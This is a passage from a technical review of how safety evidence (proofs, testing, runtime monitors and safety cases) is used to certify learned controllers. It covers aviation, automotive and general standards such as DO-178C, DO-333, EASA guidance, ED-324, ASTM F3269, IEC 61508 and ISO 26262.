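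The usual objection to indefeasibility is that nobody can think of everything. Rushby answers that the standard is valuable because it is demanding, and that it gives reviewers the definite job of looking for defeaters. This is a good defence of indefeasibility as a working method, but a less convincing one of it as a standard for belief, because some people can imagine more than others, and a team with little imagination will meet the standard sooner. The hallway team, for example, might have thought before their first drive that they had met it.

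### How much a proof inherits from its premises

The proof about the scalar loop holds for every sequence of disturbances up to 0.5. Suppose that testers record the disturbance for 10,000 steps and never see a larger one. If the steps are independent, the failure-free bound gives 95% confidence that a larger disturbance has a probability below 3 in 10,000 per step. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, and

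$$36{,}000 \times \frac{3}{10{,}000} \approx 11.$$

So the record does not rule out a rate of about 11 violations of the premise per hour. The independence assumption is also optimistic. Ten thousand steps take less than 17 minutes, and if the disturbance is wind, a gust lasts much longer than a tenth-of-a-second step, so it affects many steps in a row.

A violation does not always push the state out of range. From $x = 0$, only a disturbance above 1 does that, so 11 an hour is an upper bound on how often the state leaves the range, and probably a loose one. To lower that bound to one in a billion hours by recording disturbances, the testers would need three billion hours of records, the same number of hours they would need to test the controller without any proof.

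With the proof, the testers can measure the wind instead of the controller. Weather stations have recorded wind for decades, and their records stay relevant when the developers retrain the network, as long as somebody redoes the proof. An operator can also restrict flights to days with a mild forecast. The proof needs only a limit on $w$, not its full distribution. Rushby recommends stating knowledge about the world as constraints of this sort, because doubts about a car's maximum stopping distance are easier to settle than doubts about all the equations in a braking simulator.

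### How Assurance 2.0 assesses a case

Bloomfield and Rushby judge a case by whether its argument is sound, how probable its conclusion is, what could defeat it and which doubts remain. Soundness comes first and is a yes-or-no matter. An argument is sound only if every reasoning step is deductive and the evidence for each premise passes its threshold.

In judging evidence, they separate what a team measured from what it would like to conclude. "No disturbance exceeded 0.5 in 10,000 steps" is a measurement. "Disturbances in service never exceed 0.5" is the useful claim, and getting from one to the other takes an argument. If the team flew only on days when the pilot thought the weather suitable, the measurement is correct and the useful claim may be false. (Their own example is from the Second World War, when Abraham Wald advised putting armour where returning bombers had the fewest bullet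 holes, because the bombers hit there had not returned.)

For a sound case, Bloomfield and Rushby then combine the confidence in the premises. Multiplying the five figures in the table gives 0.912. This is valid if the assessor judged each row assuming the others hold, as Bloomfield and Rushby think assessors do. A more cautious rule adds the doubts, which total 0.0901 here, and gives a confidence of at least 0.9099 however the rows depend on one another. Under either rule, making the proof infallible would raise confidence by about 0.0001, while halving the doubt about disturbances would raise it by about 0.025. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers for such comparisons and attach little significance to their absolute size.

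They admit that deleting the row about the sensor raises the product to 0.931, even though it makes the case worse. Their safeguard is to check that the argument is deductive before calculating its probability. Without the sensor row, the argument is no longer deductive, so nobody should calculate its probability.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway raised a broader objection to such numbers. They took 12 published methods for quantifying confidence in safety arguments and altered the examples that the methods' inventors had used. Bloomfield and Rushby report that every method could then give implausible results. They suspect that the methods failed because they combine assessments of soundness and strength, which Assurance 2.0 keeps separate. Their explanation is reasonable, but as of 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby had not tried their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

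Reviewers record their doubts as defeaters attached to particular claims. If the team cannot resolve a defeater, the claim it is attached to loses its support but may still be true. For example, if the team discovers that a recorder clipped every value at 0.5, its data no longer give a reason to believe that disturbances stay below 0.5, but they don't show that disturbances exceed it either. The team then has to change the case or the system.

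Developers may leave a doubt unresolved if the risk from it is small enough, but they have to keep count of these doubts. Suppose an analysis tool cannot determine whether certain lines of code are safe, so people check them by eye. Ten such lines might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

### What a proof adds to testing

Let $\theta$ be an assessor's belief, before any testing, that a controller is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety-relevant failure however long it runs. Suppose that it otherwise fails at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. After $t$ hours without a failure, her belief in perfection should be

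$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

With $\theta = 0.5$ and $t = 10{,}000$ hours, her belief rises to 0.73 if an imperfect controller would fail once in 10,000 hours ($\lambda = 10^{-4}$). If it would fail once in a hundred million hours ($\lambda = 10^{-8}$), her belief rises only to 0.500025, so more than a year of continuous running gives her almost no evidence about the rare fault.

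A proof can raise $\theta$ no matter how rare failures would be, because it covers unlikely states as thoroughly as common ones. If it justifies $\theta = 0.99$, then with $\lambda = 10^{-8}$ the chance of a failure in the next hour drops from $5 \times 10^{-9}$ to $10^{-10}$. But a proof about the equations cannot justify 0.99 by itself, and the whole safety case in the table supports a $\theta$ of about 0.91.

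The assessor does not know $\lambda$. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo developed for this problem, therefore uses the value of $\lambda$ that gives the most pessimistic result. This value is neither very high nor very low, because a very high rate would have shown up in the tests and a very low one would do little harm later. With $\theta = 0.95$ and $t$ failure-free hours, the chance of another $10t$ hours without failure is at least 96%, whatever the rate. With the flat prior from the discussion of testing, it would be 9%.

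Bloomfield and Rushby add that an authority can start with assurance for a few aircraft over a few months, rather than for the type's whole service life. Testing for 10,000 hours might be enough for this initial period, and the authority can rely on growing experience after that.

This makes certification look far more achievable than the three billion hours did, but nearly all of the 96% is the floor that $\theta$ provides without any testing. An authority therefore needs good grounds for $\theta$, and the best that Rushby offers is history. He reports that no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software developed to aviation's highest assurance level. (As far as he knew, the software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes met its requirements, and the requirements were wrong.)

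Learned controllers have no such history, and they may also lack the reasons that a safety case is supposed to present. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) point out that the reasons for believing a system safe have to come from its design, because writing a case cannot create them, and that machine-learned systems may not have the necessary structure. Networks small enough to verify are an exception. Other networks can be put into a larger design whose safety depends little on them.

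### Two programs that fail together

One such design is the majority vote among separately written programs, but the programs tend to fail together, which limits the benefit. Knight and Leveson measured this tendency in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities separately write an anti-missile program from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all the programs on a million more.

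Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would fail on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance. The most striking pair came from different universities. One program failed 323 times, and the other failed on every one of those tests. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in three million tests.

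The students had misunderstood the same things. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless on paper but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders as seen from a given point.

Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one short program and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. Their result refutes the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, but several versions may still be safer than one. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misstating it. The question matters again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability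 via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions written by a single model probably share more misconceptions than those written by the experiment's students, who came from two universities.

Lines of evidence can share errors, as two test campaigns in the same simulator do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for evidence that, given what the assessor has already seen, would be surprising if the claim were false. Suppose that after the first campaign she is 90% confident that a controller is safe. The second campaign would almost certainly succeed if the controller is safe, but it would also succeed perhaps nine times in ten if the controller is unsafe, so success raises her confidence only to 91%. Now suppose a verifier would prove the controller safe eight times in ten if it is safe and once in ten if it is not. A proof would raise her confidence from 90% to 98.6%.

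### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a pair of systems for which one can multiply the probabilities after all. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody would believe that it had no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in a thousand demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

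Let $p_A$ be the chance that the main channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the chance that the backup is imperfect. Both have to go wrong for the system to fail. If one assumes pessimistically that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does, then

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible channels would be a mistake, because the channels tend to fail on the same hard demands. But whether the backup has a fault depends on its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known, a failure of the main channel therefore does not change the probability that the backup has a fault.

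In practice assessors have to estimate both numbers, and a single misunderstood requirement could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability $C$ for causes common to both channels, which gives a bound of

$$C + (1-C)\,P_A P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates if there is no common cause. With $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$, the result is about 2 in 100,000. If a formal proof then made the backup's imperfection a hundred times less likely, the bound would fall only to about 1 in 100,000, because nearly all of the remaining risk is in $C$. A proof of the backup against a wrong requirement does nothing about that.

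Littlewood and Povyakalo address the same difficulty in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. One of their results avoids $C$ by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$, and 90% confident of the same for $p_B$, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. This is a statement of confidence and not an estimate of risk, because the failure probability could be almost anything in the remaining 15%.

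### Runtime monitors

An aircraft in flight can't be safely shut down the way a reactor can, so it needs a controller that keeps working and a simpler runtime monitor that can switch control to a fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this arrangement, known as Simplex, for vehicles and robots that use large neural networks. Tests find the network's failure modes and help set the monitor's thresholds, while formal verification covers the fallback.

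For the scalar plant $x' = 1.1x + u + w$, a monitor can keep the state in range whatever network proposes the command $u$. The monitor accepts $u$ if $|1.1x + u| \le 0.5$ and otherwise sends $-0.6x$. In both cases, $|1.1x + u| \le 0.5$ for the command sent whenever $|x| \le 1$, so the next state also satisfies $|x'| \le 1$ for disturbances $|w| \le 0.5$. Developers can therefore retrain the network without changing this proof.

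Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound to such designs. If the controller violates a safety limit at a rate of $F_A$ per hour and the monitor has a probability $P_B$ of being imperfect, the rate of missed violations is at most

$$M + F_A \times P_B,$$

where $M$ covers faults in parts that both rely on. With $P_B = 10^{-3}$, a target of $10^{-9}$ requires a controller that violates its limits less than once in a million hours. Three million failure-free hours would support that, a thousandth of what the controller would need alone. This assumes that $M$ is negligible and that the fallback always works.

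Shared sensors are the obvious threat to the assumption about $M$. If the sensor in the scalar example reads 20% low, a true state of 1 appears as 0.8. The monitor then accepts commands that can take the state to 1.22, and even the fallback can let it reach 1.12.

A monitor can also check the wrong thing. In 2005 an Airbus A340 lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer gave correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. A separate system detected the low level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that system's warning unless both fuel computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, a property from the safety case that would have revealed the problem much earlier.

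False alarms can be dangerous too. In 1997 the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset the system because it was specified to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. A verified monitor for a learned controller could also meet its specification and still raise a false alarm in the rare conditions for which it exists, so the safety case has to cover false alarms as well as missed ones.

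Monitors can also check the premises of the safety case itself. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching monitors to individual claims, so that a claim reopens when sensor data contradict an assumption behind it. They have worked out only the design stage so far, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) present tools that rerun the proofs and update the case when a robot's software design changes, though people still have to restate any requirement that has changed.

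### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod case

In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard that caused the fire, and that the people responsible for the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

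Leveson, who worked on the program experiment, has since argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. The criticism applies especially to $\theta$, which an assessor can raise simply because they are impressed. Thirty years without this accident was evidence about the Nimrod's safety, but it was no reason to stop looking for hazards.

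Rushby accepts that confirmation bias is the main objection. He once proposed having programs check the logic of large cases so that people could concentrate on the premises. This could have saved the Nimrod only if somebody had then examined the fuel system closely. His more direct answer is to have several reviewers with different points of view search for defeaters, and to record their questions and the developers' answers. Some engineers go further and start from the claim that the system is unsafe, then try to refute it. This gives developers a reason to collect objections, though the people refuting them may still want the system to pass.

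Bloomfield and Rushby cite a successful use of this approach on the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They write that the systematic use of defeaters is new and that people still need to evaluate how best to raise and answer them.

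## What aviation standards accept as evidence

Aviation authorities normally ask developers of aircraft software to show that their work meets a fixed list of objectives, rather than to present a safety case. The argument that meeting these objectives makes the software safe is mostly unwritten. This approach has a good record for hand-written code. Regulators are now adapting it to learned components, and must decide for each new objective whether to accept a proof, a set of tests, or either.

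### Reviews, tests and coverage in DO-178C

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. The developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Many of these are reviews, such as checking that the code agrees with the design.

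The developer must derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must reach every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose that a cruise control opens the throttle if the driver has engaged it and the car is either too slow or climbing. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

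| Engaged | Too slow | Climbing | Throttle opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the driver has engaged the system, which shows that this condition affects the outcome by itself. The first and third rows show the same for speed, and the last two for the slope. With $n$ conditions, the minimum is usually $n+1$ tests, while an exhaustive check would need $2^n$.

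None of this yields a failure rate. The developer picks tests to exercise requirements, so they are not a random sample of flying, and the bound of $3/t$ on the failure rate after $t$ hours without failure does not apply. DO-178C offers no guidance on statistical models of software reliability because the committee that wrote it did not have enough confidence in their results. A certifier who accepts level A software relies instead on inductive evidence that the process catches most errors and that software developed under it has a good record in service. Learned components have no such record, and coverage is not a useful measure for them.

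### When a proof may replace a test

A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. It came out with DO-178C, and its main conditions are these:

1. The notation must have a precise, mathematically defined syntax and meaning.
2. The method must be sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and the developer has to justify this.
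3. The developer must state and justify every assumption, for instance about the processor or the range of the input data.
4. Where proofs replace the tests that coverage would have measured, the developer must show that they cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is itself complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows and nothing that nobody asked for.
5. If the proof is about source code, the developer must show that the compiled program still has the proved properties.

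Some tests on the actual computer remain compulsory, because a proof about code cannot establish that the code works with the hardware.

A neural network meets the first condition easily, since it is a mathematical function. The second is harder to meet, because a verifier that is sound for real numbers can still prove something false about a network that runs in floating point. The justification therefore has to cover the arithmetic. The fourth condition is probably the main obstacle. Every part of hand-written software has a documented purpose, but the properties that researchers proved about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks constrained only certain situations. Bak and Tran found near-collisions in behaviour that those properties did not constrain.

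There is an exception for networks that replace an existing algorithm. If a network has to reproduce a lookup table, "never differs from the table by more than this much" is a complete requirement, and a verifier or an exhaustive test can check it. (Whether the table was right is then somebody else's problem, though not a smaller one.)

### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, from March 2024, turns the V into a W. Developers work down from the requirements to the data and training, then up to a check of the trained model. They go down again to convert the model for the on-board computer, then up again to check the installed version and integrate it with the sensors and the rest of the system.

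Conventional methods still apply at the top of the W and to the code that runs the installed model. Learning assurance covers the stages in between. Issue 02 is guidance, not a rule, but EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, names it as the basis for future rules.

| What the applicant has to show | Evidence that EASA anticipates |
|---|---|
| The data are complete and representative | Statistical tests and expert review |
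| The model generalises to new inputs | A statistical bound, confirmed on test data |
| Changes to the training data or the starting weights do not upset the training | Analysis of the effects of such changes |
| Small input errors do not upset the trained or the installed model | Verification cases from the whole operational design domain |
| The model copes with adverse conditions | Test cases, with formal methods as a possible addition for the trained model |
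| Conversion for the on-board computer has preserved the model's properties | Specific methods, such as formal ones |

**Data.** To judge whether a data set is complete, EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. With ten conditions (speed, slope, load and so on), each divided into ten ranges, there are $10^{10}$ boxes, and most will be empty whatever the team does. For the closing checks on the model's performance, EASA asks only for coverage of all pairs of conditions. If this means every combination of two ranges, there are 45 pairs of conditions with 100 combinations each, and a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover all 4,500. Those tests could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as one that occurs only with a heavy load, on a steep slope and in a strong headwind.

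Representative data must follow the distribution that the system will meet in service. For simple quantities such as altitude, standard statistical tests can compare the data with that distribution. EASA acknowledges that this is not enough for images, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds. It also wants applicants to decide what a technique must achieve before they choose one, so that they do not justify a data set after the fact.

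The demands for completeness and representativeness conflict. If fog occurs in one flight hour out of a thousand, a representative set of 100,000 images has about 100 foggy ones, which may be far too few to train or test on. Adding 10,000 more foggy images makes the set more complete but less representative. A team can deal with this by weighting its results, much as in importance sampling, but then it has to know how common fog is. EASA's research project concluded that completeness must be assessed case by case, usually with extensive expert judgement.

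EASA requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds" but concedes that the theoretical bounds for large networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, applicants may derive a bound from a large separate test set, so in practice they meet this objective by testing.

**Stability and robustness.** For the scalar controller $u = -0.6x$, a sensor error of 0.1 changes the command by 0.06, whatever the state. Such a stability claim covers every input in the domain, so it is well suited to proof. EASA nevertheless anticipates "verification cases", including ordinary and extreme conditions, which leaves the choice of method open. For robustness, it calls formal methods promising but says research has so far limited them to local evaluations, meaning proofs about inputs near one chosen point.

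That is a severe limitation where it holds. Suppose a network has five inputs and each proof covers 1% of the range on either side of a point. One proof then covers

$$0.02^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

of the domain, and a thousand proofs cover about three millionths of it. But the description was already too pessimistic for small networks. The 2017 proofs about ACAS Xu covered whole regions of its input space, and tools now settle most such claims within seconds.

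EASA also suggests using a verifier to find inputs on which the network fails and retraining with those inputs included. This is a good use of the verifier, but the retrained network is a different function, so proofs about the old network do not apply to it.

**Preserved properties.** EASA leans most towards proof where the applicant has to compare the trained model $f$ with the installed one, $g$. It expects that specific methods such as formal ones will be necessary, although elsewhere it also mentions running both on the same test data. A proof would establish that

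$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the domain.}$$

If conversion rounds the scalar controller's 0.6 to 19/32, which is 0.59375, the commands differ by at most 0.00625 for states between $-1$ and 1. One can treat this difference as another disturbance in the closed-loop proof. Proof suits this objective well because the comparison is between two mathematical objects and requires no premise about weather or sensors.

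Issue 02 also sets out what an applicant has to redo when an approved model is moved to a new location or processor. If a system approved for one airport is to be used at another, the applicant has to meet most of the objectives on data, generalisation and verification again. If only the on-board processor changes, EASA expects the evidence about learning to remain valid, and the applicant repeats the work on implementation.

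### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

EASA tested formal methods with the avionics company Collins Aerospace in a joint project called ForMuLA, which published its report in April 2023. EASA describes the project's purpose as finding formal methods that could serve as efficient means of compliance with the learning assurance objectives. The test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so the network is not part of a control system and there is no closed loop to verify.

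According to EASA's summary, the project showed how formal methods and supporting statistics could address data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. In a presentation on the Collins work, Cofer (2023) assigned data quality to statistical methods, and stability, robustness and monotonicity to formal verification.

Stability here means that a small error in the readings cannot change the estimate by more than a stated amount. Monotonicity means that if a reading that indicates wear rises and nothing else changes, the predicted life does not rise. An engineer can state the monotonicity requirement from knowledge of bearings, without looking at the training data, which partly answers the complaint that learned functions have no requirements to verify.

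A network can have both properties and still give wrong estimates. For example, a network that output "500 hours" for every bearing would be stable and would satisfy the monotonicity requirement. Only data from real bearings can show how close the estimates are to actual bearing lives. The project therefore supports using proofs to rule out certain kinds of bad behaviour and statistics to assess accuracy.

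EASA's summary also says the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. Collins contributed three networks of differing complexity to the verification competition as a realistic aviation problem. The networks estimate remaining useful life, and Ladner and colleagues still include them in 2026.

Collins has also tried to move the boundary between proof and statistics. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a way to bound a network's error on unseen inputs by formal means, where the usual bounds are statistical and hold only with some stated confidence. Any such proof needs a premise about the right answers between the examples. In the simplest version, suppose that the correct output changes by at most $K$ per unit of input and the network's output by at most $L$. If the error at every example is at most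 $e$, and no input is further than $r$ from an example, then the error anywhere is at most

$$e + (K + L)\,r.$$

With $e = 0.01$, $K = L = 1$ and $r = 0.05$, the bound is 0.11. A verifier can establish $L$, and the team can check $e$ and $r$. If the network imitates a known algorithm, somebody can also prove a value for $K$. For a bearing, $K$ depends on how metal wears, so it has to be measured.

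### The European proposals and ED-324

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the European Union's AI Act and offer what EASA's consultation page calls "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI in aviation. The rules cover two of the agency's levels of AI: Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which can decide or act by themselves under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

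The comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan reported that the agency had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that week, also listed only the first proposal. So as of September, the rules had not moved beyond consultation.

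Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper*, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3, or advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Of these additions, Level 3 matters most for learned controllers, because many are meant to steer without anyone watching each command. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and calls this the last concept paper in its current plan.

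The industry standard, ED-324, is late. SAE International will publish it in the United States as ARP6983. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target date. EUROCAE now lists 31 December 2026 and still describes the document as a draft. Its working group next meets on 7 December, just over three weeks before the new date.

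The first issue of ED-324 will cover only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service, and only software up to level C. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027, which will include an analysis of what ED-324 lacks for it but will not be a standard. The controllers of the model racing car in the hallway were trained by reinforcement learning, so the first issue would not cover them.

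Stopping at level C also keeps the standard within reach of testing, whether or not the committee intended that. Level C covers failures with major effects, which the FAA limits to about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or four months for a hundred units running continuously. The same hundred units would need 34 years for hazardous failures, at $10^{-7}$, and 3,400 years for catastrophic ones. DO-178C does not assign failure rates to software, so this is only a comparison of scale, but it suggests that statistical evidence could provide most of the justification at the levels now open to learned components and would be inadequate at the two closed levels.

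SAE and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based and write that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This seems too simple. The neural airship controller performed very well on average but failed in certain unlikely gusts. Testing it against a performance threshold would reveal these failures only if the test set contained those gusts.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

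The FAA has not published a general set of objectives for learned components. It prefers to learn from individual projects, and it records how each will comply in an issue paper, a document it already uses for novel designs of all kinds. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the leading example, which comes from Collins Aerospace. One of them, Darren Cofer, works there.

The Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow algorithm with a compact neural network and chose a level D function on purpose, so that everybody could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without much risk. The company submitted:

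- a description of the network, its use and its operational design domain
- an account of the training data and the training procedure
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements

The FAA approved an issue paper on that basis. It gave no relief for the network's being only one part of a larger program.

This precedent is useful but narrow. The evidence was documentary and empirical. The network imitates an algorithm that can supply the right answer for any input, so testers could in principle produce as many test cases as they liked. A controller that learned something nobody had programmed before would have no such reference. The network's output is also only a suggestion, which the pilot reads and may ignore.

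In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which applicants should expect to write requirements and provide evidence: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, its expected error, the level of confidence in its output, its sensitivity to input changes, and the completeness of the data. Formal methods could directly address sensitivity and parts of the behaviour. Expected error and confidence are statistical by definition, and completeness depends on knowing the domain.

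The FAA also worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the model they install. This objection is notable because the FAA has long accepted DO-178C, which also emphasizes the development process. But the concern is reasonable, because reviewers cannot read a network's weights as they can read source code, so they need more evidence about the finished network, from either proofs or tests.

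*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, by NASA researchers (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), lists the evidence that the FAA might ask for. The list includes formal methods for specifying, analysing and checking properties, alongside evidence about data, performance and the conversion to on-board hardware. The researchers expressly leave open how much evidence would be enough for a given level of risk, which a certifier will have to decide.

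The contrast with Europe is smaller in practice than on paper, because EASA also handles applications one at a time until its rules take effect. Its AI Roadmap 2.0 notes that certification projects already apply the concept papers through special conditions (requirements that an authority writes for one design). But the European applicant starts from a long list of objectives, while the American one negotiates the evidence mostly from scratch. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that companies will have to do the work twice and recommend joint pilot projects.

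### Bounding the controller with ASTM F3269

All of these routes require evidence about the learned component. ASTM F3269 instead describes how to contain a complex function, learned or not, with a runtime monitor that can switch control to a fallback. The standards organisation ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision widened it to aircraft systems generally.

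The complex function may then have less assurance than its role would otherwise require, but the monitor, the switch and the fallback need the level of assurance that the hazard calls for. Developers can write these three parts by hand, to requirements that people can read, so DO-178C applies to them as usual, and developers can use formal proofs as evidence under DO-333. F3269 does not require formal proof, but applicants still need evidence that the monitor triggers early enough, that the fallback works from any state in which it might take over, and that false alarms do not create hazards of their own.

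Proving the monitor correct looks like the most practical use of proof that current standards allow for a learned controller in a critical role, because the monitor is small and stays the same when the developers retrain the network. It is less clear how much credit EASA would give for such a proof. The agency's initial policy excludes learned components from levels A and B and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report, allows no reduction in assurance merely because the component is part of a larger system. An applicant would have to argue that the monitor lowers the level the network needs in the first place.

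### The documents compared

| Document | Status | What it asks of proof | What it asks of empirical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use since 2011 | Nothing compulsory | Tests derived from requirements, with code coverage that depends on the level |
| DO-333 | In use since 2011, optional | A sound method, justified assumptions, complete requirements, and properties that survive compilation | Some tests on the actual computer |
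| EASA *Concept Paper* | Issue 02 from March 2024; comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed in August 2026 | In Issue 02, probably needed to show that conversion preserved the model's properties; optional for robustness | In Issue 02, statistics on the data, bounds confirmed on test sets, and cases for stability and robustness |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 and responses pending in September | No final requirement yet; the rulemaking builds on Issue 02 | No final requirement yet; the rulemaking builds on Issue 02 |
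| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026; reinforcement learning report due June 2027 | Not settled, but the approach is performance-based | Evidence on data quality and performance, in proportion to the level |
| FAA issue papers | Case by case; one approved for a level D network | Whatever the FAA and the applicant agree | Data and training records, test results, and evidence on six model characteristics |
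| ASTM F3269 | Published in 2017, revised in 2021 | Nothing compulsory; proof is an option for the monitor and the fallback | Evidence that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work when needed |

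## What road, machinery and general safety standards accept as evidence

Outside aviation, many safety-critical control systems fall under IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, or an industry-specific adaptation of it. IEC 61508 lists formal methods in its main tables, next to testing and review, whereas the aviation guidance puts them in an optional supplement, DO-333. IEC 61508 also rates how strongly it recommends each technique at each level of risk.

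### Recommendations by integrity level

The developer first works out how much risk a safety function has to remove, which sets the function's safety integrity level (SIL). A function that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and less than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4. Nobody can calculate such a rate for software, so the software's SIL determines which techniques the developer should use.

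ISO 26262, the adaptation for road vehicles, has levels A to D. The developer scores each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often the situation arises (1 to 4) and for how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (1 to 3). A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A cruise control that suddenly accelerates might score 3, 4 and 2, the last because most drivers would brake in time. In a car without a driver, the last score rises to 3 and the fault moves from level C to level D.

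| Technique for verifying software | Lowest level | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508: formal proof | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| IEC 61508: running and testing the program | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| ISO 26262: formal verification of program units | no recommendation | no recommendation | recommended | recommended |
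| ISO 26262: tests derived from requirements | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

Under IEC 61508, a developer can leave out even a "highly recommended" technique if they explain why and the assessor agrees. The standard also offers semi-formal notations, such as state diagrams, as an alternative to formal ones for specifying requirements, so a SIL 4 project can do without formal specification too. ISO 26262 rates formal verification no higher than "recommended".

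It also has a "proven in use" route for components with a long service record. At level D the record has to cover about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant failure. This is the failure-free bound again, for one failure in a billion hours but with only 70% confidence:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.3)}{10^{-9}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^9 \text{ hours}.$$

A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate the required hours in a little over three years, but only if nobody changed the design. Developers who retrain a network every few months can therefore hardly use this route.

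Both standards assume that a person wrote the software. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write that conventional functional safety standards have not addressed the peculiarities of machine learning. IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and advises against using it at SIL 2 and above.

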